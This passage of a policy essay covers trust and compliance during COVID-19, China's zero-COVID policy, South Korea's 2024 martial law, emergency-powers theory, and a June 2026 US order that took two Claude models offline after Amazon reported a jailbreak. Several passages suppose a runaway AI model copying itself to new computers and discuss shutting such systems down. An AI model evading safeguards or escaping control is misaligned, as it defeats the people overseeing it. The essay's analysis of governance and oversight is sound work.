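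The table gives the main results. The vaccine column covers only upper-middle-income and high-income countries, since many poorer countries could not get enough doses.

| Factor | Infections per head | Deaths per infection | Vaccine coverage | Largest fall in people's movements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More trust in other people | Fewer | No link | Higher | No link reported |
| More trust in government | Fewer | No link | Higher | No link reported |
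| Less corruption | Fewer | No link | Higher | Larger |
| Electoral democracy | No link | No link | Not tested | Not tested |
| Pandemic-preparedness scores | No link | No link | Not tested | Not tested |

Denmark is at about the 75th percentile for trust in government and for trust in other people. Bollyky and colleagues calculated that if every country had at least Denmark's level of trust in government, the world would have had 12.9% fewer infections (95% uncertainty interval 5.7% to 17.8%). For trust in other people, the reduction would have been 40.3% (24.3% to 51.4%). They estimate 433 infections per 1,000 people worldwide, so these reductions would have lowered the rate to about 377 and 259 respectively. The calculation assumes that trust caused the difference, and they warn that they did not design the study to establish causes.

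Neither kind of trust predicted deaths per infection. This fits the idea that trust works by changing behaviour, which affects how many people catch a virus, while an infected person's risk of dying depends more on age. Fewer infections would still have meant fewer deaths.

The preparedness scores came from the Joint External Evaluations, which the WHO runs to find gaps in countries' defences, and from the Global Health Security Index. Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic had low scores but kept infections and fatality ratios low. Neither tool was meant to predict how a particular pandemic would go, so these results don't show that laboratories and plans are useless. Bollyky and colleagues think the scores don't account for poor leadership and dysfunctional politics.

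Trust in other people accounted for 16.5% of the variation in infections between countries and trust in government for 7.4%, while about 60% remained unexplained.

### Trust in other people

The stronger result rests on a survey question about whether most people can be trusted, which doesn't mention government. Levi's idea of contingent consent suggests why the answer might matter. People have less reason to stay at home if they expect their neighbours to keep holding parties. In experiments, Gächter and colleagues also found that people's behaviour depended on what others did.

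But trust in other people may also be a proxy for other factors. Bollyky and colleagues tested each factor separately, and low trust in others was closely correlated with income inequality and corruption. People in unequal countries may have caught the virus more often because they couldn't afford to miss work, regardless of how much they trusted others.

*Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* (Marziali, Hogg and colleagues, 2024) compared 374 US counties, so differences between national governments can't explain its results. It found fewer deaths where more people trusted others, but the effect was small. A county where 10 percentage points more people trusted others had an estimated 2.5 or so fewer deaths per 100,000, while one with 10 points more Republican voters had about 33 more. The study had only about 29 survey respondents per county, spread over 16 years. Other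 research cited in the paper found more deaths where people trusted one another more, possibly because trusting people meet more often.

It isn't clear how trust would have reduced infections. Vaccination can't be the whole explanation, because Bollyky and colleagues found the link between trust and fewer infections in the first ten months of the pandemic, before vaccines were available. Staying at home could also explain it, but they report that people cut their movements more only where there was less corruption. But they measured only the largest fall in movement, so they would have missed differences in how long people kept their movements down.

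These results offer limited support for the view that democratic legitimacy helps in an emergency. Electoral democracy predicted neither infections nor fatality ratios, and the finding on trust in government is less secure than the finding on trust in other people, which elections can't create. When the Niskanen Center rechecked the *Lancet* data with simple correlations, infection rates were lower where people trusted one another, officials were less corrupt and incomes were more equal, but they were not significantly correlated with trust in government. The result on corruption is more encouraging, since democratic legitimacy also depends on law and accountable procedure, which ought to keep officials honest.

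### Democracy and death counts

Early in the pandemic, democracies appeared to do worse. *Political regime, data transparency, and COVID-19 death cases* gives a correlation of 0.38 between countries' democracy scores and the deaths per million they had reported by 12 December 2020. Most of the studies that Sorsa and Kivikoski reviewed also link democracy with more recorded infections.

Those comparisons rely on what governments chose to report. Neumayer and Plümper (2022), in *Does 'Data fudging' explain the autocratic advantage?*, compared official COVID-19 deaths with excess mortality, the number of deaths from all causes above the number expected from earlier years. The gap was larger in autocracies, and they conclude that any autocratic advantage probably exists only in the official figures. A government can produce such a gap without inventing numbers, by counting only people who died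 in hospital or had tested positive. Turkey stopped publishing its figures for deaths from all causes. A gap can also arise innocently, for example when crowded hospitals turn away patients with other illnesses, so Neumayer and Plümper controlled for infection rates, vaccination and national wealth.

According to Gizmodo's *Roughly half the world's governments underestimated covid deaths by the millions*, Shayo and Karlinsky found that 62 countries had under-reported deaths. They estimated the true toll over two years at about 12.47 million, compared with the official count of 5.08 million. Neumayer and Plümper point out that low counts make people less careful and give governments a reason to impose weaker rules.

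Researchers who used excess deaths disagree about whether democracy helped:

- Landman and Smallman-Raynor found that democracies did worse on reported deaths but not clearly worse on excess mortality.
- Knutsen and Kolvani (2022), in *Fighting the Disease or Manipulating the Data?*, attribute most of the democracies' higher reported tolls to under-reporting by autocracies. Among countries with high state capacity, they found that democracies had fewer actual deaths.
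- A study of 78 countries, which its authors describe in The Conversation's *Stronger democracies have seen fewer excess deaths during COVID*, found what the title says for the period up to September 2021.
- *Does Democracy Save Lives?* (2025) also found lower excess mortality in more liberal democracies.

*Political and Social Correlates of Covid-19 Mortality*, which used data from the first months of the pandemic, found that state capacity mattered more than accountability to citizens. McMann and Tisch (2021), in *Democratic Regimes and Epidemic Deaths*, make the largest claim for democracy, estimating that it lowers deaths in epidemics generally by about 70%. They attribute this to free elections and checks on the executive. Such checks may work partly by limiting corruption, which would fit the *Lancet* result. In this explanation, accountability saves lives by changing what governments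 do, whether or not the public trusts them.

### When trust makes people less careful

Trust could also make an epidemic worse. People who think the government has the virus under control may take fewer precautions, and a government that trusts its citizens to be sensible may put off compulsory rules. *Trust and the Coronavirus Pandemic* (Devine, Gaskell and colleagues, 2021) reviewed twelve early studies and found some support for both effects. European Union countries with more trust adopted restrictions later, and in a ten-country survey, people who trusted their government saw less risk from the virus. Sweden, where trust is high, relied mostly on people's own judgement.

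The same review found that trusting people complied more and that countries with more trust had fewer deaths, so complacency didn't outweigh the benefits of trust in those studies. Most of the studies covered rich democracies, and some relied on people's reports of their own behavior. In one Danish survey, 30% claimed to have isolated themselves for the entire epidemic.

Devine and colleagues also found that in the United States trust could increase non-compliance when citizens trusted people who encouraged it. Trust makes people more likely to follow a leader's advice, even when that advice is mistaken.

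In a survey of 2,305 people in China, respondents who trusted the government more complied slightly more. *Risk-driven or authority-based?* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) presents the survey as further evidence that trust can reduce compliance, but its figures don't support this. Worried respondents trusted the government less, so worry had a negative indirect effect on compliance. The survey's measure of worry also included fear of losing a job or being locked down, so some respondents may have feared the policy more than the virus.

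### Trust over time in England and Germany

In many countries trust in government rose at the start of the pandemic, as it often does in a crisis. In England this increase had disappeared by October 2020. In *Public trust in the Government to control the spread of COVID-19*, Boehm, Boadu and colleagues (2023) think one cause was the news in May that Johnson's adviser Dominic Cummings had broken lockdown rules by travelling to Durham with his family. Levi's theory would predict this effect.

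Boehm and colleagues surveyed the same 873 people eight times between October 2020 and December 2021. Trust was low throughout, but it rose and fell. Around New Year 2021, when infections were at their peak, 28% trusted the government a great deal or a fair amount to control the virus. By March, with vaccination under way and infections falling, 44% did. By December, about a third did. The sample had too few Conservative voters, who trusted their party's government far more than others did, so the true figures were probably somewhat higher.

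Many people with little trust in the government wanted stricter rules. In about half of all answers, respondents said the measures did not go far enough, and only 18% of those trusted the government to control the virus, compared with 76% of people who thought the measures were about right. A public that distrusted its government might therefore still have obeyed stricter orders. Boehm and colleagues say it remains unclear whether more trust would have produced more compliance.

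The decline was clearer in Germany. *Autonomous and policy-induced behavior change during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Zozmann, Schüler and colleagues, 2024) used 36 rounds of polling, with 43,106 answers, from April 2020 to April 2022. The share of Germans who found the government's information credible fell unevenly over that period, as did the share who thought its measures adequate. Some people who stopped approving thought the measures went too far, and others thought they did not go far enough.

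As time went on, Germans also saw less risk at the same level of infection. They cut their movements less in the autumn of 2020 than in March, although many more people were infected. Zozmann and colleagues had no direct measure of compliance, so they could only infer that it fell along with trust.

They also tried to separate obedience from self-protection, using phone data from the 16 German states. Between 1 October and 24 December 2020, reported infections rose from 13 to 193 per 100,000 people a week. In their model, this rise alone cut movement by a little over 20%, and stricter rules cut it by about another 9%. If so, most of the change in behaviour came from people reading the news and deciding for themselves. The split is rough, because a new lockdown is also a sign that the danger is serious. Private caution depends on people being able to see the danger. Someone told to disconnect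 a computer because of a hidden AI system would have no daily case count, and would have to rely much more on the government's word.

### Zero-COVID in China

China's policy relied far less on people choosing to be cautious. From 23 January 2020 to 6 December 2022, the government required masks, traced contacts, isolated patients and quarantined anyone exposed. It tested everyone in areas where cases appeared and locked those areas down. Bollyky and colleagues estimate that about one person in 1,000 in China had caught the virus by the end of September 2021, the lowest rate of any country they studied.

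The policy became harder to sustain with the arrival of the Omicron variant, which spreads much faster. In spring 2022 the authorities confined most of Shanghai's 25 million people to their homes for about two months. By November the variant was spreading across the country despite further lockdowns, and on 11 November the government eased the rules slightly.

On 24 November a fire in an apartment block killed ten people in Ürümqi, a city in the Xinjiang region that had been under restrictions for more than three months. Many people believed that lockdown barriers had kept residents from escaping, which officials denied. Over the next few days protests spread to Shanghai, Beijing, other cities and dozens of universities. Many protesters held up blank sheets of paper, and some in Shanghai called on China's leader, Xi Jinping, to resign. The police detained some protesters. On 7 December the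 government abandoned zero-COVID.

The virus then infected about nine in ten people within weeks. China's disease-control agency confirmed about 81,000 deaths in hospitals up to 30 January 2023. Fung, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Excess mortality in Mainland China after the end of the Zero COVID*, reviewed the research on the true toll and found four national estimates of excess deaths, from 0.71 to 1.87 million. The highest comes from *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy*. Du, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate of COVID-19 Deaths, China, December 2022–February 2023*, estimated 1.41 million deaths using a model of how the virus spread.

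All these figures are uncertain because researchers had no access to national death records and relied on sources such as obituaries, household surveys and internet searches for funeral terms. The two studies in the review that used official records covered only small parts of Shanghai. In one district, 20,990 people died in eleven weeks, compared with about 7,650 expected from earlier records. That is strong evidence of a very large wave, but a national total can't be worked out from one district.

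### Obedience without correction

For *Trust as a catalyst*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 1,395 survey responses from 25 provinces in those same weeks of November and December 2022. Respondents rated how often they followed each rule, from 1 (never) to 5 (always). Showing a health code averaged 4.85, showing a test certificate 4.80 and staying in during lockdowns 4.74. Measures that were harder to check scored lower, with 4.42 for wearing masks and 3.90 for keeping a distance.

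Respondents who were more satisfied with the government reported more compliance. The link was a little stronger for masks, handwashing and distancing (0.28 on a standardised scale) than for rules that officials could check (0.21). The compliance model predicts a difference in this direction, because feeling obliged to obey adds little where almost everyone who disobeys gets caught, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

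The survey can't show what China as a whole thought, because Chen and colleagues recruited university students, who were easy to reach. Of the respondents, 77% were women and 93% were under 24. The survey measured trust by asking about satisfaction, and the central government scored 4.10 out of 5 during the most widespread street protests in decades. Some respondents may have hidden their views. Others answered after the restrictions had ended, and their satisfaction may partly have been relief. Even honest answers would have left out the most important opinion, since a student could follow every rule and still think the policy should have ended months earlier.

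People in China seem to have obeyed lockdowns of whole cities for a remarkably long time, though not everywhere until the end. The government's more serious failure was not preparing well enough for the end of the zero-COVID policy. By September 2021 a billion people had received a full course of Chinese-made vaccines, but two doses of one of the main vaccines were only about 55% effective at preventing death among people over 80, and Chinese vaccines worked less well against Omicron. The government never authorised foreign mRNA vaccines for its own citizens. In late November 2022 health officials said that only about two thirds of people over 80, the group most likely to die, had completed the basic course.

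The Chinese government had also been warned. In May 2022 researchers published a model that projected 1.55 million deaths if zero-COVID ended without preparation, along with advice on reopening in stages. Seven months later the government reopened almost all at once, at the start of winter. In a democracy, opposition parties or newspapers might have pressed the government about the forecast. In China the visible pressure came from street protests. It isn't clear how much the protests mattered, since the government first eased restrictions two weeks before them and the virus may already have been out of control.

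The policy as a whole may still have saved lives. *Inferring China's excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic*, which produced the lowest of the national estimates, suggests that China had about 1.48 million fewer deaths than normal while the rules lasted. Subtracting the deaths after the reopening leaves about 767,000 lives saved. Even the highest estimate of the final wave is about 1.3 deaths per 1,000 people, while Bulgaria, Bolivia and Namibia had each lost more than 4 per 1,000 by September 2021. Bulgaria and Namibia held competitive elections throughout, and Bolivia returned to them in October 2020, so the right to vote a government out did not guarantee a low death toll.

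Democracies were often late to correct mistakes too. In the autumn of 2020 the British government drifted from its scientists' advice while infections climbed. On 19 December it cancelled its planned relaxation of the rules for Christmas, and newspapers attacked it for the U-turn. A third national lockdown followed on 6 January. The correction came too late for many people, but the government made it within weeks, and by February trust in its handling of the virus was higher than before.

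A government that ordered a dangerous AI system shut down would face the same problem of how to end the order. Zero-COVID gave China almost three years to prepare, and much of the policy's value depended on how the government used that time. Officials who ordered a shutdown would need to repair or replace the system while it was off, and decide early what evidence would justify switching it back on.

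## Emergency powers refused and abused

Most of the pandemic research is about whether the public obeyed. But orders reach officials, police officers and soldiers first, and if they don't carry them out, the public may never have to decide whether to obey. South Korea faced a test of this in December 2024, when its elected president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the legislature. He had to lift martial law about six hours later.

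### Six hours of martial law in Seoul

Yoon won the presidency in 2022 by less than one percentage point, and by late November 2024 only about a fifth of Koreans approved of his performance. The opposition controlled the National Assembly, and Yoon claimed it had paralysed the government by impeaching officials and cutting the budget. On the evening of 3 December he called 11 ministers to his office. Several later testified that he told them his decision without asking what they thought, as Kim (2026) reports in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*. An appeals court found that he had left out nine other ministers or told them too late.

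| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 10:30 p.m. | Yoon declares martial law on television |
| 11 p.m. | A military decree bans the activities of the Assembly and political parties |
| Shortly before midnight | Special forces land at the Assembly by helicopter |
| About 1 a.m. | Legislators vote 190 to 0 to demand an end to martial law |
| About 4:30 a.m. | The cabinet lifts it |

South Korea's constitution requires the president to lift martial law when a majority of all 300 legislators demand it, so Yoon's opponents needed 151 legislators in the chamber. Police blocked the gates, so some legislators climbed over the wall, and others never got in. Staff and citizens barricaded the doors against the soldiers. Of the 190 legislators who reached the chamber, 18 belonged to Yoon's own party.

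Yoon had meant to stop the vote. According to *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*, an English translation of the Constitutional Court's verdict, he told the special forces commander and others to break down the doors and "drag out all the people in there". Soldiers broke windows and entered the building but did not drag anyone out of the chamber. The commander, Kwak Jong-geun, later testified that he had decided not to carry out the order. A colonel at the capital's defence command testified that he had refused to clear the helicopters because nobody would tell him what the flight was for, and they arrived more than half an hour late. Another colonel told reinforcements to wait on the far side of a bridge. The deputy head of the intelligence service ignored a request to help locate 14 people for possible arrest.

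Other officials obeyed. The national police chief ordered a complete blockade of the Assembly. Troops at the National Election Commission took staff members' phones and filmed the computer systems without a warrant. Yoon's defence minister and his head of military counterintelligence, who had both attended his old high school, did much to organise the operation. Yoon got a plan and a deployment by filling top posts with loyal men, but completing the operation depended on people of lower rank, many of whom he had never met.

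The Constitutional Court credited the quick vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who did only the minimum. That is probably right, but the officers who described their own reluctance were under investigation and had good reason to stress it. Some of the restraint may also have come from their superiors. The judges who later convicted Yoon accepted that there had been efforts to limit live ammunition and physical force, according to Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea*.

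### Whether the refusal helped or harmed the state

Yoon had won an election, commanded the armed forces and had a constitutional power to declare martial law, but he still could not get his order carried out. This should worry anyone who wants a government to act firmly in an emergency. The compliance model set out earlier may explain why this can happen even in an army, where open refusal is easy to detect and severely punished. An officer who asks for clarification or drives slowly looks much like one who is confused, so this kind of resistance is hard to detect. Obeying was also risky. In the 1990s South Korean courts had convicted two former presidents over the 1979 coup and the killing of protesters in Gwangju in 1980, so soldiers knew that an order from the top might not protect them.

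In a real emergency, spending half an hour asking about the purpose of a helicopter flight could do serious harm. That delay might be too long if an AI system were copying itself to new computers.

But there was no real emergency in Seoul. The Constitutional Court examined each of Yoon's reasons. The Assembly had proposed 22 impeachment motions during his term, but only two impeachment trials were in progress that night. The budget cuts had not reached a final vote, and Yoon only suspected election fraud. He could have used his veto or gone to the Constitutional Court over any of these complaints. On 4 December 2026 an appeals court sentenced him to 23 years in prison over drone flights into North Korea, ruling that he had approved them to create conditions for martial law, as The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026) reports.

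The soldiers who hesitated protected the state from a false emergency, and South Korea corrected a president's error in one night. The second reading fits this case much better than the first. But it depends on people being able to see whether the emergency is real, which might not be possible with AI. In South Korea, anyone with a phone could see that no army had invaded and no city was burning. Officials can only block false emergencies without blocking real ones if they can tell them apart. If the evidence of danger were a classified report on an AI model's behaviour, even a conscientious colonel would have to guess.

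Yoon was unpopular, skipped the legal procedure and had no visible crisis to point to, and it is also unclear which of these weaknesses mattered most. A popular president might have got further with the same order, and an unpopular one facing a real attack would probably have had the army's full support.

### Prosecuting the people who obeyed

The Assembly's first attempt to impeach Yoon failed on 7 December because his party boycotted the vote. The second passed a week later by 204 votes to 85 and suspended him from office. When investigators came to arrest him on 3 January 2025, about 200 guards and other presidential personnel blocked them. On 15 January most of the guards stood aside. The Constitutional Court unanimously removed Yoon on 4 April, and voters chose his rival Lee Jae-myung as president in June.

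The criminal cases took longer. In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld Yoon's seven-year sentence for bypassing the cabinet, falsifying the proclamation and using the guards to resist arrest. He had already received a life sentence in February 2026 for leading an insurrection, the most serious charge. He has appealed that sentence, and so have the prosecutors, who want the death penalty. The court will rule on 26 January 2027.

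The sentences given to Yoon Suk Yeol's subordinates may matter more for the next emergency than his own. In the insurrection trial, the defence minister received 30 years, the national police chief 12 and the head of the Seoul police 10. The national police chief, Cho Ji-ho, told the appeals court that he deeply regretted not actively opposing the orders (journalist Yoon Min-sik, *Appellate ruling for Yoon Suk Yeol's insurrection*, 2026). But the trial court acquitted two other men because it lacked evidence that they knew of and shared the aim of overturning the constitutional order.

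In November 2026 the Supreme Court made a similar distinction in the case of the former prime minister, Han Duck-soo. It ruled that he had joined the insurrection by pressing ministers to sign the decree after Yoon announced it. According to Xinhua's *S. Korea's top court overturns ruling, orders retrial* (2026), it did not find him guilty for helping to assemble the cabinet beforehand, and it sent the case back to a lower court.

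These rulings make blind obedience riskier, which is presumably what most Koreans want. They may also encourage officials to avoid learning what an order is for. In a real emergency, an official who remembers the sentences might wait for a written legal opinion before acting.

### Powers granted and then misused

Yoon's emergency failed partly because crowds could reach the Assembly, whereas emergency measures during the pandemic kept people at home. In *Coronavirus and the (Wannabe) Dictators*, Nygård, Methi and Rustad (2020) tracked government abuses linked to the virus, from arrests of critics to police brutality. Most of the cases they found dated from mid-March to mid-April 2020. They were willing to forgive some overreaction in those weeks, but found that governments did not later correct it. Their list relied on media reports, so it probably missed many cases.

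*Pandemic backsliding*, a V-Dem Institute study by Edgell, Lachapelle and colleagues (2021), scored 144 countries from March to December 2020 on seven kinds of violation of democratic standards, including emergency measures with no time limit, restrictions on the legislature or the media, and abusive enforcement. V-Dem's *Democracy Report* for that year found major violations in nine democracies and moderate ones in 23, while more than half of all autocracies had major or moderate violations. Countries with more violations did not have fewer deaths, so there is no sign that governments were trading democratic standards for safety. Some of the violators may have falsified their death counts, but correcting for that would make them look worse.

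Hungary was the best-known case of abused emergency powers among countries that hold elections. On 30 March 2020 its parliament voted by 137 to 53 to let Viktor Orbán's government rule by decree for as long as the emergency lasted, with no end date. The law also introduced prison sentences of up to five years for spreading falsehoods that hampered the response to Covid-19. Some of the government's decrees did little to contain the virus. One halved state funding for political parties, and another moved the local business tax paid by a large factory from Göd, an opposition-run town, to a county that the ruling party controlled.

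Nygård and colleagues predicted that such powers would be hard to take back. In a narrow sense they were wrong about Hungary, since parliament ended the emergency in June 2020, less than three months after passing the law. But parliament also gave the government a new kind of health emergency. The government declared another full emergency that November and a third in May 2022, citing the war in Ukraine, and parliament kept extending the third for more than three years. Orbán faced none of the resistance that Yoon did. His party had a two-thirds majority, the first declaration answered a real epidemic, and officials only had to carry out decrees that looked like ordinary paperwork.

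*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2021) covers 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and finds that a democracy was 75% more likely to decline under a state of emergency. If the risk in an ordinary year were 4%, it would rise to 7%, so most emergencies would still do no lasting damage. The estimate is a correlation, and part of it must reflect the kind of leader who declares emergencies. A president who already plans to weaken the courts has a motive to declare one, and a war or an economic collapse can harm democracy even if no one declares an emergency.

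### Whether law can limit emergency powers

Theorists who favour strictly limited emergency powers usually begin with the Roman Republic's temporary grants of power to one man. In *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), the political scientist Clinton Rossiter argued that democracies need something similar to survive great crises. Two of his eleven conditions for using it safely are that the people who will hold the power should not decide whether an emergency exists or when it ends. Yoon broke the first of these two conditions, as the Korean constitution allowed him to.

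John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino (2004), in *The Law of the Exception*, pointed out that established democracies now seldom use the emergency clauses in their constitutions. Instead, their legislatures pass ordinary statutes that temporarily give the executive extra powers. This keeps the legislature involved, but the statutes can easily become permanent.

In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a schedule for limiting emergency powers. The executive acts alone for a week or two, until the legislature can meet. A simple majority can then extend the emergency for about two months. The next two months need 60% of the votes, the two after that 70%, and every later extension 80%. South Africa's constitution similarly requires a majority for the first extension and 60% for later ones.

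In Hungary's 199-member parliament, the 70% stage of Ackerman's rule would have required 140 votes. Orbán's government won 137 for its 2020 law, and his party held 135 seats after the 2022 election, so any emergency longer than about four months would have needed opposition support. The rule would also have changed Yoon's incentive to block the Assembly. In South Korea, martial law continues until legislators vote it down, so keeping them out of the chamber prolongs it. Under Ackerman's rule, it would lapse unless they voted for it, so a president who locked them out would end his own powers within weeks. The rule would not slow the first response, because the executive needs no vote for the first week or two, and a sudden AI emergency might last no longer than that.

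The German jurist Carl Schmitt rejected all such schemes. In *Political Theology* (1922) he defined the sovereign as whoever decides that a situation is exceptional. Because no law can list future emergencies in advance, he thought someone must always stand outside the law and decide. Schmitt later joined the Nazi party, which had ended German democracy partly through emergency decrees. South Korea's Constitutional Court rejected something close to his position when it ruled that it could review a declaration of martial law even though the decision was highly political. But the ruling came four months after the declaration, and on the night itself legislators, citizens and soldiers decided whether an exception existed.

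Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule make a more practical case in *The Executive Unbound* (2011), arguing that legislatures and courts know too little and move too slowly to control a modern executive, and so defer to it in a crisis. They think public opinion, elections and the need to be believed restrain presidents, and that law adds little. Much in American history supports their view. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein notes in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025) that US courts have usually deferred in emergencies, apart from a few famous exceptions, and that the country has more than 40 national emergencies in force.

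Both sides can cite South Korea as evidence. Posner and Vermeule could say that politics stopped Yoon, since the soldiers held back when they saw how few people supported him. But under South Korean law, a majority vote in the legislature required him to lift martial law, so everybody knew what to do next. Legislators knew that 151 of them had to reach one room, the soldiers knew what the vote would mean, and the cabinet had a recognised way to back down. Without that rule, the 190 politicians who voted would only have been protesting. So law seems to have worked by giving people who already objected a common plan, which is a smaller role than Ackerman hopes for but a larger one than Posner and Vermeule allow.

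### When software replaces the officials

All these theories assume that a ruler needs many people to carry out an order. Rozenshtein, a former US Department of Justice lawyer, argues that AI could change this. He thinks practical limits have always constrained presidents more than the constitution has. The federal government employs nearly three million people, who can delay an instruction, misread it or fail to hear of it, and one president can't supervise them all.

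Rozenshtein describes how AI could remove a limit on presidents' control of federal agencies. Officials would train a model on a president's speeches, orders and posts until it could predict what the president would want on questions the president has never considered. Agencies would check every memo and recommendation against the model, and the president would review a sample of its decisions to keep it accurate. Another system could read employees' messages for signs of dissent. Rozenshtein cites a small precedent from early 2025, when the Trump administration used an AI model to sort federal employees' replies to an email that asked them to accept new terms or resign. He suggests that the friction presidents complain about may be part of what protects people from tyranny.

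Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) raise a similar worry in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*. They use the idea of a "narrow corridor", in which state and society are each strong enough to check the other, and argue that AI as capable as skilled people could push a country out of it in either direction. A state that automated its officials' judgement could become despotic, and a state whose citizens and companies had stronger AI than it did could lose the ability to govern. They also cite research which holds that factory employment helped democracy by making mass protest more likely and harder to suppress. If so, a government that needs fewer workers and officials has less to fear from losing their cooperation.

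It is hard to judge how far this has gone. The US government's inventory listed 3,611 uses of AI in April 2026, about half of them running or in trials, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* (2026). That count may include both meeting transcription tools and tools that flag people for investigation. Officials can still cause delays after a government adopts AI. Bullock and colleagues also describe a tax department whose AI correctly identified fraudulent firms, but whose staff were slow to act on the findings because nobody had set up a process for doing so.

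Some researchers think AI could preserve the check or improve on it. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that well-designed systems can support individual officials' judgement, provided that every responsible human answers to elected leaders. That condition would not have helped in Seoul, where the elected leader gave the order. LawAI's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* notes that reasonable people disagree about whether bureaucratic friction is a proper check, and that voters benefit when a president can carry out an agenda. Rozenshtein himself mentions designing government AI to refuse unlawful orders. Such a system might resist pressure better than a frightened colonel, but its builders would first have to decide what counts as unlawful, and a president would want to influence that decision.

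His argument about the night of 3 December is strongest for work that people do at a screen. Yoon's men had to ask the intelligence service to locate 14 people, and an official ignored them. A system with access to phone data would have supplied the locations. Han also discussed cutting off electricity and water to some media outlets, which a computer could do wherever the controls are remote. Clearing the chamber, the step that failed, would still have required soldiers, at least until robots could do it.

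A government could therefore automate some emergency tasks and leave others to people who can refuse. Finding copies of a runaway AI model is a good candidate for automation because minutes matter and nobody's rights are much at stake, whereas arresting politicians is a bad one. The hard cases are powers that could be used either to contain an AI or to suppress opponents. Equipment that can cut a data centre off from the network in seconds could do the same to a newspaper, so its operator would need to be able to tell which one an order targeted.

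## The US order that took two Claude models offline in June 2026

Yoon's order needed many soldiers and police officers to carry it out, and enough of them held back to stop it. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to restrict two of its models. Only Anthropic had to obey, and it did so in under five hours.

The government that gave the order was elected but unpopular. A month earlier, 37% of Americans approved of President Donald Trump's performance and 62% disapproved, according to AP-NORC's *May 2026 Topline* (2026). A few senior officials made the decision without a vote in Congress or a hearing in court. The case is evidence about centralised decision-making in a democracy with little public trust. Officials treated the danger as urgent but did not publicly show that anyone had exploited it to do harm.

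### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human specialists, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to selected organisations, which used it to find weaknesses in their own systems. Fable 5 was available to everyone, with extra safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

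Times in this table are US Eastern. Most come from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs an executive order that sets up voluntary government testing of new models |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | Amazon warns the government about Fable 5 |
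| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | A Commerce Department letter bars foreign nationals from both models |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Both models are offline for every customer |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department withdraws the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

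Amazon raised the alarm, although it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Its researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards, and had told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else, and they sent him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the most advanced models, including those from other companies. At least five other companies had contacted officials by Friday morning.

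Detection was fast, but it owed a lot to luck. Anthropic had tested the safeguards with the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute before the launch, and a source close to the company told Axios that officials had known the release date and raised no objection. The warning reached a cabinet member within two days of the launch partly because Jassy already had a call scheduled.

The decision took about another day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at Trump's direction, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, also pressed Amodei. They had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, and felt they had proof, according to Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap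 Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). A US official said the government also ran its own tests.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) specializes in testing AI models. Its known part in the dispute came mostly after the order that took the models offline, when one of its officials, Chris Fall, held technical meetings in Washington, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). The executive order of 2 June had spread the testing of new models among several security agencies instead of giving CAISI the central role, according to Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. So the government did consult experts before it acted, but they were intelligence officials whose assessment outsiders could not read.

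### An export licence for using a model

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's own country, so the letter also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone, although the letter had not ordered a shutdown.

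Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its regulations, the Commerce Department can inform a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The requirement applies at once, without the public notice and comment that a US regulation normally needs. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of computer chips and chip-making equipment to China and does not publish them.

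The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes several ways in which using such a letter on a commercial AI model was new. The Commerce Department had never treated a model itself as controlled technology. An earlier rule had covered only model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, and the Trump administration had declined to enforce it. The department had never treated using a model over the internet as an export, and in 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export. The letter also relied on a rule about the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia, but applied it to foreigners from every country.

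Supporters of the order can still make a legal case for it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that the regulations define technology broadly, as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include equipment for cyberattacks. A dangerous answer from a model might therefore itself count as an export. But that would justify banning all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters failed to stop such answers, so the legal question depends on the technical question the two sides disputed.

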